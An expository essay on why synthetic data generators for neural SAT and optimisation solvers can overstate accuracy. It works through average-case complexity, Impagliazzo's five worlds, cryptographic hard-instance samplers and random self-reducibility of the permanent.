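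Yehuda and colleagues used a common method to build their training data. They started with a seed set of query pairs (p, q) for which they knew whether p is contained in q, and expanded it to 15 million samples with rewrites that don't change the answer. Merging two variables or adding a condition makes a query stricter, and splitting a variable or deleting a condition makes it looser. If p is contained in q, it still is after p becomes stricter or q becomes looser. If p is not contained in q, making p looser or q stricter preserves the answer. Shuffling the conditions never changes the answer.

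These rewrites can make the label predictable from the lengths of the queries. In the list that Yehuda and colleagues give, "yes" pairs gain conditions in p and lose them in q, whereas "no" pairs gain them in q. After many rewrites, a "yes" pair will tend to have a long p and a short q, and a "no" pair a long q. A network could then score well by comparing lengths. This would fit the results, though their network may have used a different property. In the exhaustive list of 537,477,120 pairs, both queries always have two conditions, so their lengths don't help predict the label.

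They took more care to remove such clues from the larger pairs. They drew both queries at random and controlled the number of conditions per variable, since a query with many conditions on few variables is strict. Roughly half of the pairs were "yes" pairs when q had about 2/15 as many conditions per variable as p (for example, 0.4 for q and three for p). Because the same process produces "yes" and "no" pairs, superficial features should be of little help in telling them apart.

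The slides for their conference talk report a fall in accuracy of "up to 30%". Accuracy on the matching test set was 94.2%, so it would have dropped as low as about 64% if they meant percentage points, or about 66% if they meant a relative drop. Random guessing on balanced pairs would score 50%.

This is strong evidence that a test set from the training generator can greatly overstate accuracy, but not that the network failed because the problem is computationally hard. By a 1977 theorem of Chandra and Merlin, p is contained in q exactly when we can replace the variables of q so that the outputs match and every condition of q becomes a condition of p. With two conditions in each query, there are at most four ways to match them up, and a program can try all four. With 15 conditions in each, there can be 15¹⁵ ways, or about 4 × 10¹⁷. The problem becomes hard for pairs like these, and the exhaustive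 test contained none.

An efficient program could have listed and labelled all of these small pairs, so the theorem did not force the generator to miss them. The network failed on them because its training data came from a different distribution, which can happen with any problem, even an easy one. To find out whether the network could learn containment at this size, one would train it on a random part of the full list and test it on the rest.

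### Slow labels and no labels

The theorem applies only to samplers that run in polynomial time. Much of the training data for neural SAT solvers comes from a slower process, which draws random formulas and runs an exact solver on each until it finishes. Such a sampler can be complete, because it can draw any formula and label it correctly. Yehuda and colleagues describe the resulting choice between a little data from the right problem and a lot of data from an easier one as a catch-22.

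The time needed to generate labelled instances depends on their size. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) timed the standard process with CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver. They used random 3-SAT formulas near the satisfiability threshold of about 4.27 clauses per variable, where large random formulas switch from almost surely satisfiable to almost surely unsatisfiable. At 100 variables, a pair of one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula took about 9 milliseconds. At that rate, 15 million labelled formulas take less than 19 hours on one processor. At 250 variables, a pair took about 4 seconds, so the same number of formulas would take almost a year on one processor, or a few days on 100. For 500 variables, they extrapolate to about 10⁸ milliseconds per pair, which is more than a day.

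So the catch-22 hardly matters at 100 variables but is severe at 500. The theorem also applies again if the solver has a time limit. Stopping the solver after some polynomial number of steps and discarding the unfinished formulas gives an efficient labelled sampler that misses exactly those formulas.

Another way to avoid the theorem is to train without labels. The training program can count the clauses that a network's assignment satisfies, or measure the length of a route it outputs. Neither calculation requires the correct answer, so the training instances can come from any distribution we can sample, including a uniform one over all formulas. Reinforcement learning on route problems works this way. We still need labels to test the network's "no" answers, or its claim that a route is the shortest.

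In their abstract, Yehuda and colleagues limit their conclusion to methods that need a dense, uniform sample from the target distribution. This matters because many neural solvers don't need such a sample, and their users may never encounter the missing instances, as Khalil and colleagues objected.

### Formulas built around their answers

Gal and colleagues generate labelled SAT data without calling a solver, using a refined version of the coin-flipping sampler. They copy a target benchmark's clause lengths, how unevenly its variables occur, and how much slack its clauses have. A clause's slack is the number of true literals it has beyond the one it needs.

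For a satisfiable formula, the generator first picks a random assignment. For each clause it draws some variables and a slack value s, then sets the negations so that exactly s + 1 literals are true. For example, if a is true, b is false and c is true, a clause with slack 1 could be (a ∨ ¬b ∨ ¬c), in which the first two literals are true. Simpler generators pick at random among the seven clauses on three variables that are true under the assignment. Each literal then agrees with the hidden assignment four times in seven, so someone who counts how often each variable appears negated can often guess its value. Matching the slack of a benchmark removes this bias to the extent that the benchmark is free of it.

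To make an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula, the generator writes all eight clauses on three variables and surrounds them with filler clauses built as before. These are the same eight clauses as in the crude algorithm from generic-case complexity.

The method takes 3.6 milliseconds to generate a pair of formulas with 100 variables and 9.3 milliseconds for a pair with 250. It is only 1.2 times faster than CaDiCaL for formulas with up to 50 variables, but 438 times faster at 250. Gal and colleagues list much larger speed-ups for 500 and 1,000 variables, but these are based on extrapolated solver times.

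This data would be a poor substitute for the whole problem. A program can classify every generated formula correctly by looking for the eight clauses in one pass. The sampled task is therefore in P, whereas the theorem guarantees only that it is in NP ∩ coNP. Gal and colleagues acknowledge that models may overfit to regularities of the generator instead of learning what makes the problem hard.

The test formulas come from G4SATBench, a public benchmark with labels from an exact solver, so the eight-clause shortcut that works on the training data is useless on them. By a rough count, about one in 100 million random formulas with 10 variables and 55 clauses contains such a set of eight, and the fraction is far smaller for larger formulas. A program that relied on the shortcut would therefore call practically every test formula satisfiable and score 50%.

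After training on 10,000 generated formulas, their network classified 128 of the 200 easy test formulas correctly, or 64.0%. Random guessing would do that well less than once in 10,000 attempts, so the network learned something that carries over to new formulas. When they trained the same network on formulas that didn't match the benchmark's statistics, its accuracy stayed close to 50% however much data it got. But 64% is a weak result on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, which CaDiCaL solves in a millisecond or two. With only 200 test formulas, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 57% to 71%. A version without their main architectural addition scored 60.5%, a difference of seven formulas.

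The networks also output assignments, and here the scores look much higher. Training on the benchmark's own 1,600 medium-sized formulas gave assignments that satisfied 94.2% of the clauses in satisfiable test formulas, and adding 40,000 generated formulas raised this to 95.1%. A random assignment already satisfies 87.5% of three-item clauses on average. Of two existing networks, NLocalSAT improved from 94.4% to 99.0% as its generated training data grew from 250 to 10,000 formulas, while QuerySAT gained little after the first 500. An assignment is a solution only if it satisfies every clause, and even at 99%, a formula with 500 clauses has five false ones on average.

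These results support the claim that matched synthetic data can improve a heuristic. They can't show that a network has learned SAT, and the test sets would be too small for that even with perfect scores. By the rule of three, a network that got 200 out of 200 answers right could still have an error rate of about 1.5% on formulas from the same benchmark.

### Correct labels that are hard to learn

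A network can learn to give wrong answers even when a generator reaches every instance of interest and labels all of them correctly. Many optimisation problems have several best solutions, and a solver returns whichever it finds first. For example, if two one-hour tasks share a machine, their start times can be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, and both schedules are optimal. If the labels alternate between these schedules from one instance to the next, a network that minimises its average error may predict 0.5 for both start times, which makes the tasks overlap.

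Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2021) studied this effect in *Learning Hard Optimization Problems*, citing a theorem about networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. To represent a piecewise linear function with p pieces exactly, a network with k hidden layers needs at least ½·k·p^(1/k) − 1 units. With one hidden layer, 100 pieces need at least 49 units and 10,000 need at least 4,999. Labels that jump between equally good solutions add pieces that the problem doesn't require.

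They address this by choosing the labels jointly. They sort the instances, solve the last one, and work backwards. For each instance, they look for a solution as close as possible to the previous label that is no worse than the one they already have. They tried this on job-shop scheduling, in which each job is a sequence of tasks on given machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Each of their five datasets had 5,000 variants of one benchmark problem, with one machine slowed down by different amounts. Working from the slowest variant to the fastest is convenient because a schedule that allows for slow tasks remains valid when the tasks get shorter.

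The standard labels came from a commercial solver that spent up to 30 minutes on each instance. After a repair step removed overlaps, networks trained on these labels produced schedules 9% to 29% longer than the labels. With consistent labels, the schedules were 2% to 5% longer. The consistent labels took 13 hours to compute, compared with 280 for the standard ones, because the solver used each solution as a starting point for the next instance.

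Kotary and colleagues measured each network's excess against the kind of label it was trained on, so the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable. They also measured how long the commercial solver needs to find a schedule as short as the network's, which avoids this problem. That time rose from 13–27 seconds to 45–550 seconds, so the schedules did improve. In a second test, on power grids, consistent labels reduced the excess cost from 22.9% to 0.12% in the largest case. The researchers had duplicated some of the generators for this test, which created many equally good solutions and probably enlarged the effect.

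A low score can therefore come from the labels rather than from the problem or the network. The same can happen with planted SAT formulas. Gal and colleagues note that the assignment used to build a formula may not be the only one that satisfies it, so training a network to reproduce that assignment penalises it for finding other, equally valid ones. Yes-or-no labels and scores that count satisfied clauses avoid this ambiguity.

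## Whether hard instances can be generated at all

A generator that never produces a hard instance is a poor source of tests, even if its labels are perfect. Faragó's sampler covers almost every instance and still avoids all the hard ones. The main question of average-case complexity, a field Leonid Levin founded in the 1980s, is whether an efficient procedure could regularly produce instances that no efficient solver can solve.

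### What "easy on average" means

Levin's theory pairs a problem L with a distribution D over its instances, and the pair (L, D) is called a distributional problem. SAT, for example, is easy or hard on average only with respect to a particular distribution of formulas. Theorists usually require D to be samplable, meaning that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can draw instances from it. This covers any generator that people could run at scale, and Bogdanov and Trevisan suggest in *Average-Case Complexity* that it arguably covers every distribution that occurs in nature.

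The obvious definition of an efficient algorithm here is one with polynomial expected running time, but whether an algorithm meets it can depend on the model of computer. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, where it takes 2ⁿ. If all inputs are equally likely, that one input adds a single step to the mean. On a computer where every run takes the square of that number of steps, it adds 2ⁿ, and the algorithm no longer counts as efficient. Using the median doesn't solve the problem of defining efficiency, because an algorithm could take exponential time on 30% of inputs and still have a fast median.

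Levin instead requires slow inputs to become rarer as they become slower. An algorithm is polynomial on average if, for some constant c > 0, the probability that it needs more than T steps on an input of size n is at most

poly(n) / Tᶜ

Squaring the running time now only halves c. The definition also excludes the generically fast algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/n of inputs. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, interprets the definition as a limit on the person who sets the problems. A setter who samples at random needs at least some fixed power of T in time to find an instance that takes the solver T steps, so the setter has at most a polynomial advantage over the solver.

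He also gives an equivalent definition that is closer to how people use solvers. The algorithm receives an instance and a tolerance δ, and must output either the correct answer or "?". It may output "?" with probability at most δ, and its running time may grow polynomially in the instance size and in 1/δ. A typical neural solver can't meet this definition because it gives wrong answers without warning. It can at best meet a weaker definition that allows wrong answers with probability δ. In 1995 Impagliazzo didn't know whether the weaker definition is equivalent to the stronger one for NP as a whole.

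### Random graphs, easy and hard

A Hamiltonian path visits every point of a graph exactly once, moving only along existing links. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. But if a coin flip decides whether to link each pair of points in a 100-point graph, each point has about 50 neighbours, and a path almost always exists. The most likely obstacle is a point with no links, and the probability that the graph contains one is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. Quick methods find a path in nearly every graph generated this way, and the exceptions are so rare that searching them exhaustively barely affects the average running time, which is linear.

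A network tested on these graphs could score 100% by always outputting "yes".

Other problems resist this kind of attack. In *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, Levin and Venkatesan study random graphs whose links have a direction. The task is to colour some links red, green or yellow and leave a given number blank, so that every group of three points shows a permitted pattern. The graph, the number of blanks and the permitted patterns are all chosen at random, with the patterns drawn from fewer than 5⁹ (about two million) possibilities. Levin and Venkatesan prove that if this problem is easy on average, then so is every problem in NP under every samplable distribution. In that case nobody could generate hard NP instances in polynomial time, and they write that the P versus NP question would become "academic".

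A distributional problem with this property is called complete for the average case ("complete" has a different meaning here than in "complete sampler"). Levin and Venkatesan point out that a complete problem must still have many easy instances, because easy problems reduce to it too.

The proof needs a stricter kind of reduction than ordinary NP-completeness does. A translation g from (L, D) to (L′, D′) must preserve answers, as before. It must also ensure that, for every instance y, the probability that g(x) = y when x is drawn from D is at most poly(n) times the probability of y under D′. Then if a solver for L′ fails with probability ε on instances drawn from D′, using it to solve L through the translation fails with probability at most poly(n)·ε on instances drawn from D.

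Textbook reductions break this rule because they build instances out of gadgets, special parts that hardly ever occur in a random graph. The "hard" graphs they produce may therefore make up a negligible share of all graphs, as with Hamiltonian paths. Levin and Venkatesan had to build their reduction using only structures that random graphs are likely to contain.

### Why uniform instances are hard enough

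Levin's original complete problem was about tiling a square, but Bogdanov and Trevisan explain completeness with another problem, bounded halting. An instance consists of a checking program M, an input x and a time limit t, and the question is whether some certificate makes M accept x within t steps. The completeness proof uses data compression. If the distribution D gives an instance x probability 2⁻ᵏ, a good code represents x with about k bits, and a uniformly random string of that length equals the codeword with probability about 2⁻ᵏ. The compressed instances are therefore distributed roughly uniformly. A new program M′ decompresses its input and then runs the original checking program on the result.

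This works if we can efficiently compute the probabilities under D, but some samplable distributions don't allow it. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one that efficient algorithms can't distinguish from random, and therefore can't compress. In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Levin extended the result to all samplable distributions by replacing the compression with a randomised encoding. They showed that if bounded halting is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then every problem in NP is easy on average under every samplable distribution.

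Someone who wants hard NP instances and can choose the problem freely gains at most a polynomial factor by replacing a uniform sampler with a cleverer one. This holds for NP as a whole, not for each problem in it. For example, uniformly random graphs don't provide hard instances of Hamiltonian path. But we can translate random bounded-halting instances into graphs. The resulting distribution can be sampled efficiently, and it is hard on average if any NP problem is. The same translation works for SAT, though the formulas would look nothing like those in benchmarks or industrial applications.

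For NP as a whole, search is also no harder than decision on average, by a theorem of Shai Ben-David and colleagues.

The restriction to samplable distributions is essential. There is a distribution, favouring instances with short descriptions, under which any NP problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case. If an algorithm fails on any input of length n, then "the first input of length n on which this algorithm fails" is a short description of such an input, which therefore has a noticeable probability. No efficient sampler is known for such a distribution, and if NP problems were easy on average under it too, P would equal NP.

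### Five possible worlds

Nobody knows whether NP is hard on average. Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and ours must be one of them if we ignore details such as whether n¹⁰⁰ steps are feasible. He imagines each world as a contest between the young Gauss and his schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate Gauss with a problem Gauss can't solve.

| World | What holds there | Do hard instances exist? | Can we draw them efficiently? | Can we draw them with their answers? |
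|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | no | no | no |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | yes | no | no |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist | yes | yes | no |
| Minicrypt | one-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | yes | yes | yes |
| Cryptomania | public-key cryptography exists | yes | yes | yes |

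In Algorithmica, the hypothetical world where P = NP, any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. So if a neural solver fails a test there, the fault lies with the network or its training.

In Heuristica, a hypothetical world where NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average, a teacher might need a week to find a problem that a student can't solve in a day. Some efficient solver does well on any test set that can be generated efficiently. The solver may have to change with the test, because a generator can be designed to produce instances that one fixed solver gets wrong. A high score on a generated test would therefore be weak evidence that a network is correct on every instance, even if the tester had tried hard to find a difficult generator.

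Impagliazzo warns that Heuristica would still differ from Algorithmica in practice, because the time needed to solve an instance may depend on how long the instance took to arise. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as it took to come up with, and each solution leads to the next problem. The total time then triples at every step. If the first problem took a second to think up, ten steps take about 16 hours. Real instances can arise in this way, for example when an engineer optimises a circuit that is the result of an earlier optimisation.

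In Pessiland, Grouse can generate instances that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Without one-way functions, anything that is easy to compute is also easy to invert on typical outputs, so every efficient labelled sampler produces easy instances. Given an instance, Gauss could find random bits that produce it, then run the sampler on those bits to get the label. A tester in Pessiland would have to label hard instances with a slow exact solver.

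For search problems, the tester may not need the solutions. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam (2020), in *Average-case Complexity Through the Lens of Interactive Puzzles*, proved that in Pessiland some search problems are hard on average even though every instance has a solution. Their theorem assumes an NP problem that is hard at all large sizes, and it guarantees hard search instances only at infinitely many sizes. A solver that outputs no valid solution to such an instance has failed, even if the tester can't find one either.

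Livne's *On the Construction of One-Way Functions from Average Case Hardness* (2009) gives evidence that no general method can turn every sampler of hard instances into one that also outputs their solutions. If one-way permutations exist, then for any fixed polynomial limit on the number of random bits, some search problem has an efficient sampler of hard instances, but no efficient sampler within that limit covers those instances together with their solutions. This evidence is limited because checking solutions to Livne's example problem takes slightly more than polynomial time.

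In Minicrypt, Grouse can finally set a problem whose answer he knows and Gauss can't find. He picks x, computes y = f(x) with a one-way function f, and asks for any x′ such that f(x′) = y. In Cryptomania, he and a favourite student can also agree on such a problem aloud in class, so that both know the answer and Gauss doesn't. Minicrypt is enough for a tester who only needs hard instances with known answers. Impagliazzo considered Cryptomania the closest to the real world, since the RSA cipher seems secure, but he warned against treating this as established.

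### A labelled sampler that defeats every efficient solver

Now suppose that a one-way permutation f exists. This is a one-way function that maps the strings of each length one-to-one onto themselves. Suppose also that f has a hard-core bit b, meaning a yes-or-no property of x that is easy to compute from x but practically impossible to guess from f(x). Formally, for every polynomial-time randomised algorithm A and a uniformly random x of n bits,

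P[A(f(x)) = b(x)] ≤ 1/2 + μ(n)

where μ(n) is negligible, which means that it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every k. The sampler has three steps:

1. Draw x uniformly at random.
2. Compute f(x) and b(x).
3. Output f(x) as the instance and b(x) as its label.

Modular powers are a good candidate for f. Take the prime 11 and let f(x) be the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 11. For x = 1 to 10, the remainders are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, so each number from 1 to 10 appears once. Let b(x) be "upper" if x is from 6 to 10 and "lower" otherwise. If the sampler draws x = 8, it outputs the instance 3 with the label "upper".

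With a prime of 2,000 bits, computing f takes roughly 2,000 squarings and some further multiplications, which a computer does in milliseconds. Finding x from f(x) is the discrete logarithm problem. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it on ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer could solve it. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s that anyone who can guess the half noticeably better than chance can also find x.

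The choice of bit matters because some bits of x are easy to compute. If the label recorded whether x is even, a solver could raise the instance to the power (p − 1)/2, where p is the prime, and divide by p. The remainder is 1 exactly when x is even. For the instance 3 and p = 11, 3⁵ = 243 = 22 × 11 + 1, so x is even. A network that learned this rule would score 100% without coming any closer to finding x. Oded Goldreich and Levin proved that any one-way permutation can be slightly modified to give one with a hard-core bit.

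More training data doesn't help. Suppose a network reached 60% accuracy after training on polynomially many labelled pairs. We could combine the sampler, the training program and the network into one algorithm that generates its own data, trains the network and uses it to guess b(x). If training is efficient, this algorithm is too, and it would beat the bound above. The argument applies to every architecture, so any efficiently trained network should score about 50% on 10,000 test instances, give or take one percentage point.

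This sampler is also complete. Since f is a permutation, every string is equally likely to appear, and no two values of x can give the same string conflicting labels. This does not contradict the sampler theorem, because x certifies both "yes" and "no" labels, so the problem lies in both NP and coNP. Hubáček, Naor and Yogev (2016), in *The Journey from NP to TFNP Hardness*, note more generally that a hard search problem with exactly one solution per instance yields a hard problem in NP ∩ coNP in this way. They also note that one-way permutations exist only if P ≠ NP ∩ coNP, so nobody can currently prove that f exists.

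Under this assumption, an efficient labelled sampler can therefore produce a task that is hard on average. The shortcuts in the query-containment data and in the formulas with eight telltale clauses were faults of those particular generators.

### What these instances reveal about other formulas

We can use the Cook–Levin construction to write the question "is there an x with f(x) = y and b(x) = 1?" as a SAT formula that is satisfiable exactly when the label of y is 1. This gives an unlimited supply of correctly labelled SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable on average, that no efficient solver can classify much better than chance.

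These formulas would make a poor benchmark for comparing solvers. If f is one-way, good and bad solvers both score about 50% at large sizes. A solver could also fail on every long formula of this kind and still handle all the scheduling or verification formulas its users have.

A high score is also less informative than it looks. At small sizes, the network may have memorised the answers. There are only 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, and a training set of 15 million random draws would contain practically all of them. At large sizes, a high score would be a major result in cryptography, because it would show that f is not one-way or that b leaks information, but it wouldn't give us a method for SAT in general. Levin and Venkatesan note that cryptographic problems such as the discrete logarithm may turn out to be easy on average while similar problems stay hard, a possibility that only a complete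 problem rules out.

Completeness results rarely cover the instances that people test on, such as random 3-SAT formulas. Bogdanov and Trevisan write that applying the theory to natural problems is an outstanding open question and that the right techniques "have not been discovered yet". The colouring problem on random graphs is an exception, but few people need to solve it.

### From worst-case to average-case hardness

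Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, which would exclude Algorithmica. Excluding Heuristica requires a proof that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. Known barriers rule out the most direct kinds of reduction, but researchers have made real progress since 2021.

Hirahara's *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions* (2021) proves three results, each assuming that some class of problems can't be solved in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. This limit is only slightly below exponential. For n = 1,024 bits and a constant of 1, it is about 2¹⁰² steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for 2ⁿ.

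- If the limit is too low for UP, the NP problems whose "yes" instances each have exactly one certificate, then NP is hard on average.
- If it is too low for the polynomial hierarchy, then the hierarchy is hard on average.
- If it is too low for NP, then some NP problem with a samplable distribution has no algorithm that is both fast on average and comes with a quick way to estimate its running time on each instance.

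The UP assumption looks plausible because some candidate one-to-one functions seem to take exponential time to invert. But researchers conjecture that some of these functions are hard to invert even on average, so the theorem adds little to our confidence that hard instances can be drawn. The theorem matters because it shows that worst-case hardness alone would be enough. The result for NP is closer to the original question, but its conclusion is weaker, since a solver with unpredictable running times could still be fast on average.

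SAT can't support the NP assumption. A 3-SAT formula with m clauses takes about m·log m bits to write, because each variable needs a name. Trying all assignments takes 2^(O(m)) steps, which is 2^(O(n/log n)) when n is the length in bits, and this is already within the assumption's limit. Hirahara suggests problems such as finding the smallest circuit that produces a given table of outputs, for which nobody knows a method much faster than exhaustive search.

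The proofs rely on time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within t steps. If NP is easy on average, then estimating this length is easy even in the worst case. Roughly speaking, an algorithm can use such estimates to find a certificate for an instance x by trying short programs. The number of programs it must try depends on how much the shortest description of x shrinks when the time limit rises from t to some polynomial in t. The description starts at about n bits and can only shrink, so if we raise the limit repeatedly, about log n times, at least one step shortens it by no more than about n/log n bits. Using that step gives the bound of 2^(O(n/log n)).

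*A Simpler Proof of the Worst-Case to Average-Case Reduction for Polynomial Hierarchy* (Goldberg and Kabanets, 2022) shows that if NP is easy on average, the shortest description of two strings together is about as long as the shortest description of one plus the shortest description of the other given the first.

Whether the bound can be lowered from 2^(O(n/log n)) to a polynomial is open even for the polynomial hierarchy, a case theorists must settle before they can settle the one for NP. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that this question is equivalent to one about Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose we can efficiently distinguish strings that a short program prints in t steps from strings that no program of nearly that length prints even in poly(t) steps. The question is whether we can also do this when the larger limit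 is only t + poly(n). In both tasks, the programs may consult a solver for problems in the hierarchy. They also constructed an oracle, a hypothetical subroutine available to every algorithm, relative to which the answer is no. A proof that the answer is yes must therefore use techniques that fail when such subroutines are available, which rules out many standard ones.

A related open question, listed in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), is whether P would equal NP if we could efficiently decide, for every string, whether a program of a given length prints it within a given time.

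In *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* (2025), Ilango and Lombardi construct families of one-way functions for which guessing inputs at random is essentially the best attack. An attacker with time T succeeds with probability at most T/2ⁿ, up to a polynomial factor. They make two assumptions. The first is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists with sub-exponential security. This is a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally large programs that compute the same function. The second is that deciding whether a circuit with n inputs ever outputs 1 takes circuits of size at least 2ⁿ/poly(n) in the worst case. These one-way functions would give testers hard instances together with their answers, which Hirahara's theorems don't provide.

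But all known ways to construct obfuscation rely on assumptions that already imply NP is hard on average. Ilango and Lombardi acknowledge that this made a similar earlier argument look circular. Their own result raises the level of hardness. With sub-exponential security, an attack might take 2^√n steps, which is only about a million for n = 400, whereas breaking their functions would take close to 2⁴⁰⁰. Without such an assumption, they write, it is still possible given current knowledge that NP is exponentially hard in the worst case but easy on average.

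## Problems where success on random instances carries over to all instances

No one has proved that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness for NP as a whole, but for some individual problems there is a short proof. These problems are random self-reducible, which means we can solve any instance by combining the answers to a few instances that each look uniformly random. We can therefore turn a solver that does well on random instances into one that works on every instance.

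### The permanent

The standard example is the permanent of a matrix. For an n × n matrix M,

Per(M) = the sum, over all permutations σ of 1, …, n, of M(1, σ(1)) · M(2, σ(2)) · … · M(n, σ(n))

The permanent of an n × n matrix M is the sum of all products that take exactly one entry from each row and each column. If the rows of M are (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the terms, so here it is ad − bc. Determinants are easy to compute, but the best known exact methods for the permanent take about 2ⁿ steps.

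Suppose every entry of the matrix is 0 or 1, and a 1 in row i and column j means that worker i can do job j. The permanent then counts the ways to give each worker a different job. Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing it is complete for #P, the class of problems where the task is to count an instance's certificates. A program that computes permanents could therefore count the satisfying assignments of any formula and so tell whether there are any, which makes the permanent NP-hard.

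The argument below uses arithmetic modulo a prime p, which keeps only the remainder after division by p. The p possible remainders form a finite field. Remainders modulo several different primes still determine the exact permanent if the product of the primes is larger than the permanent. For a 10 × 10 matrix of zeros and ones, the permanent is at most 10! = 3,628,800, so the primes 13, 17, 19, 23, 29 and 31 are enough because their product is about 87 million.

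### A random line through a matrix

*On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets* (Feigenbaum and Fortnow, 1993) traces the argument to a construction by Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum, which Richard Lipton applied to the permanent. Suppose we want Per(A) modulo p for a particular matrix A, and we have a solver that is usually right on uniformly random matrices.

1. Draw a matrix R uniformly at random.
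2. Ask the solver for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R, …, A + (n + 1)R.
3. Find the polynomial g of degree at most n that passes through these n + 1 values, and output g(0).

This works because each entry of A + tR is linear in t and each product in the permanent multiplies n entries. Per(A + tR) is therefore a polynomial in t of degree at most n, and its value at t = 0 is Per(A). For any fixed non-zero t, tR is uniformly random because R is, and adding A preserves this, so each query on its own is a uniformly random matrix, whatever A is. Interpolating the polynomial takes n + 1 non-zero values of t, so p must be at least n + 2.

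For 2 × 2 matrices, the third step uses the formula g(0) = 3g(1) − 3g(2) + g(3). Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), R has rows (5, 1) and (2, 7), and p = 13. Then A + R has rows (6, 3) and (5, 11), and its permanent is 66 + 15 = 81, or 3 modulo 13. The queries for A + 2R and A + 3R give 5 and 3. The formula therefore gives 9 − 15 + 3 = −3, or 10 modulo 13, which matches the permanent of A computed directly, 1·4 + 2·3 = 10.

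### From 1% of random matrices to every matrix

For n = 10, the smallest prime that works is 13, and there are 13¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10¹¹¹, matrices over this field. Suppose a solver is wrong on 1% of them. For any matrix A, each of the 11 queries has a 1% chance of hitting an error, so the chance of at least one error is at most 11%, even though the queries are related to one another. The procedure is therefore right with probability at least 89% on every matrix. Because this probability comes from the random choice of R, we can repeat the procedure with a new R each time and take a majority vote. With 11 repetitions, or 121 calls to the solver, the chance of a wrong result falls to about 1 in 2,000. With 21 repetitions, it is about 1 in 290,000.

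If the solver makes no errors on 300 random test matrices, the rule of three bounds its error rate at 1% with 95% confidence. Because success on random matrices carries over to all matrices, the test supports a claim about all 2.5 × 10¹¹¹ of them. For SAT, even 10,000 correct answers support only a claim about most formulas from one generator.

The claim is about the solver combined with the correction procedure. The solver alone could be wrong on every matrix of zeros and ones, the kind used to count things like job assignments. Only about one matrix in 10⁸¹ is of this kind, so random tests would almost certainly miss the errors. The corrected solver would still handle these matrices, because the correction procedure runs the original solver on random matrices instead. *Testing Correcting*, an introduction to these methods, points out that neither the test nor the correction depends on what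 the program is. Both therefore apply to a neural network.

### What the inference needs

The test needs true labels, which take about 2ⁿ steps each to compute. This is feasible for n = 10 but not for n = 100. A self-test can replace the labels. The permanent of a k × k matrix can be computed by multiplying each entry of the first row by the permanent of the matrix left after deleting that entry's row and column, then adding the results. *Testing Permanent Oracles* (2012) uses this rule to compare a solver's answers at each size with its answers at the size below, down to 1 × 1 matrices, where the answers can be checked directly. The test accepts solvers that are right on 90% of matrices at every size and rejects those that are wrong on more than 30% at some size. It therefore requires a solver for all smaller sizes, even when only 100 × 100 matrices are of interest.

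The error rate must also be low enough for the majority vote to work. Each repetition must be right more than half the time, which the bound guarantees when the error rate is below 1/(2n + 2). This threshold is about 4.5% for n = 10 and 0.5% for n = 100.

A larger field relaxes this limit. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) describes querying more points on the line than the polynomial needs, then using the Berlekamp–Welch algorithm, a decoding method for error-correcting codes, to recover the polynomial despite some wrong values. With N points and degree n, the algorithm tolerates up to (N − n − 1)/2 wrong values. The field with 13 elements has only 12 non-zero points, so for n = 10 the algorithm cannot correct even one error. With 127 elements there are 126 points, of which 57 may be wrong. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) states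 more generally that being right on two thirds of random inputs is enough for any polynomial of degree above 9, if the field has more than 12 times as many elements as the degree.

If more than half of the values are wrong, several polynomials may fit the solver's answers equally well, and a further step has to pick out the right one. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) proves that it is still #P-hard to compute the permanent correctly on a fraction α of random matrices, modulo a prime above (3n/α)², which is 9 million for n = 10 and α = 1%.

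The solver also has to behave the same way during testing as when the corrector queries it. If it doesn't, perhaps because someone retrained it in between, the error rate measured in testing no longer applies.

These results make a high score on random matrices very informative, but also unlikely at large sizes. If polynomial-size networks got such scores at every n, the corrected networks would compute all permanents and hence decide SAT, so NP would be in P/poly. By the last theorem, even networks that stayed at 1% accuracy as n grew would surprise theorists, if the primes were large enough.

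### Why SAT solvers can't use the same method

For SAT, we would have to turn a formula φ into a few random formulas whose distribution doesn't depend on φ, and then work out the answer for φ from theirs. Renaming the variables at random and swapping some of them with their negations doesn't achieve this, because it preserves the number of clauses and the number of satisfying assignments.

The random-line argument for the permanent doesn't directly carry over to SAT. Any function that assigns 0 or 1 to strings of n bits, including SAT, extends to a polynomial of degree at most n over a larger field, and the argument works for this polynomial. But it queries points whose coordinates are mostly neither 0 nor 1, so they don't represent formulas. The polynomial's value at such a point is a weighted sum of the answers for all 2ⁿ strings, which a SAT solver gives no direct way to compute.

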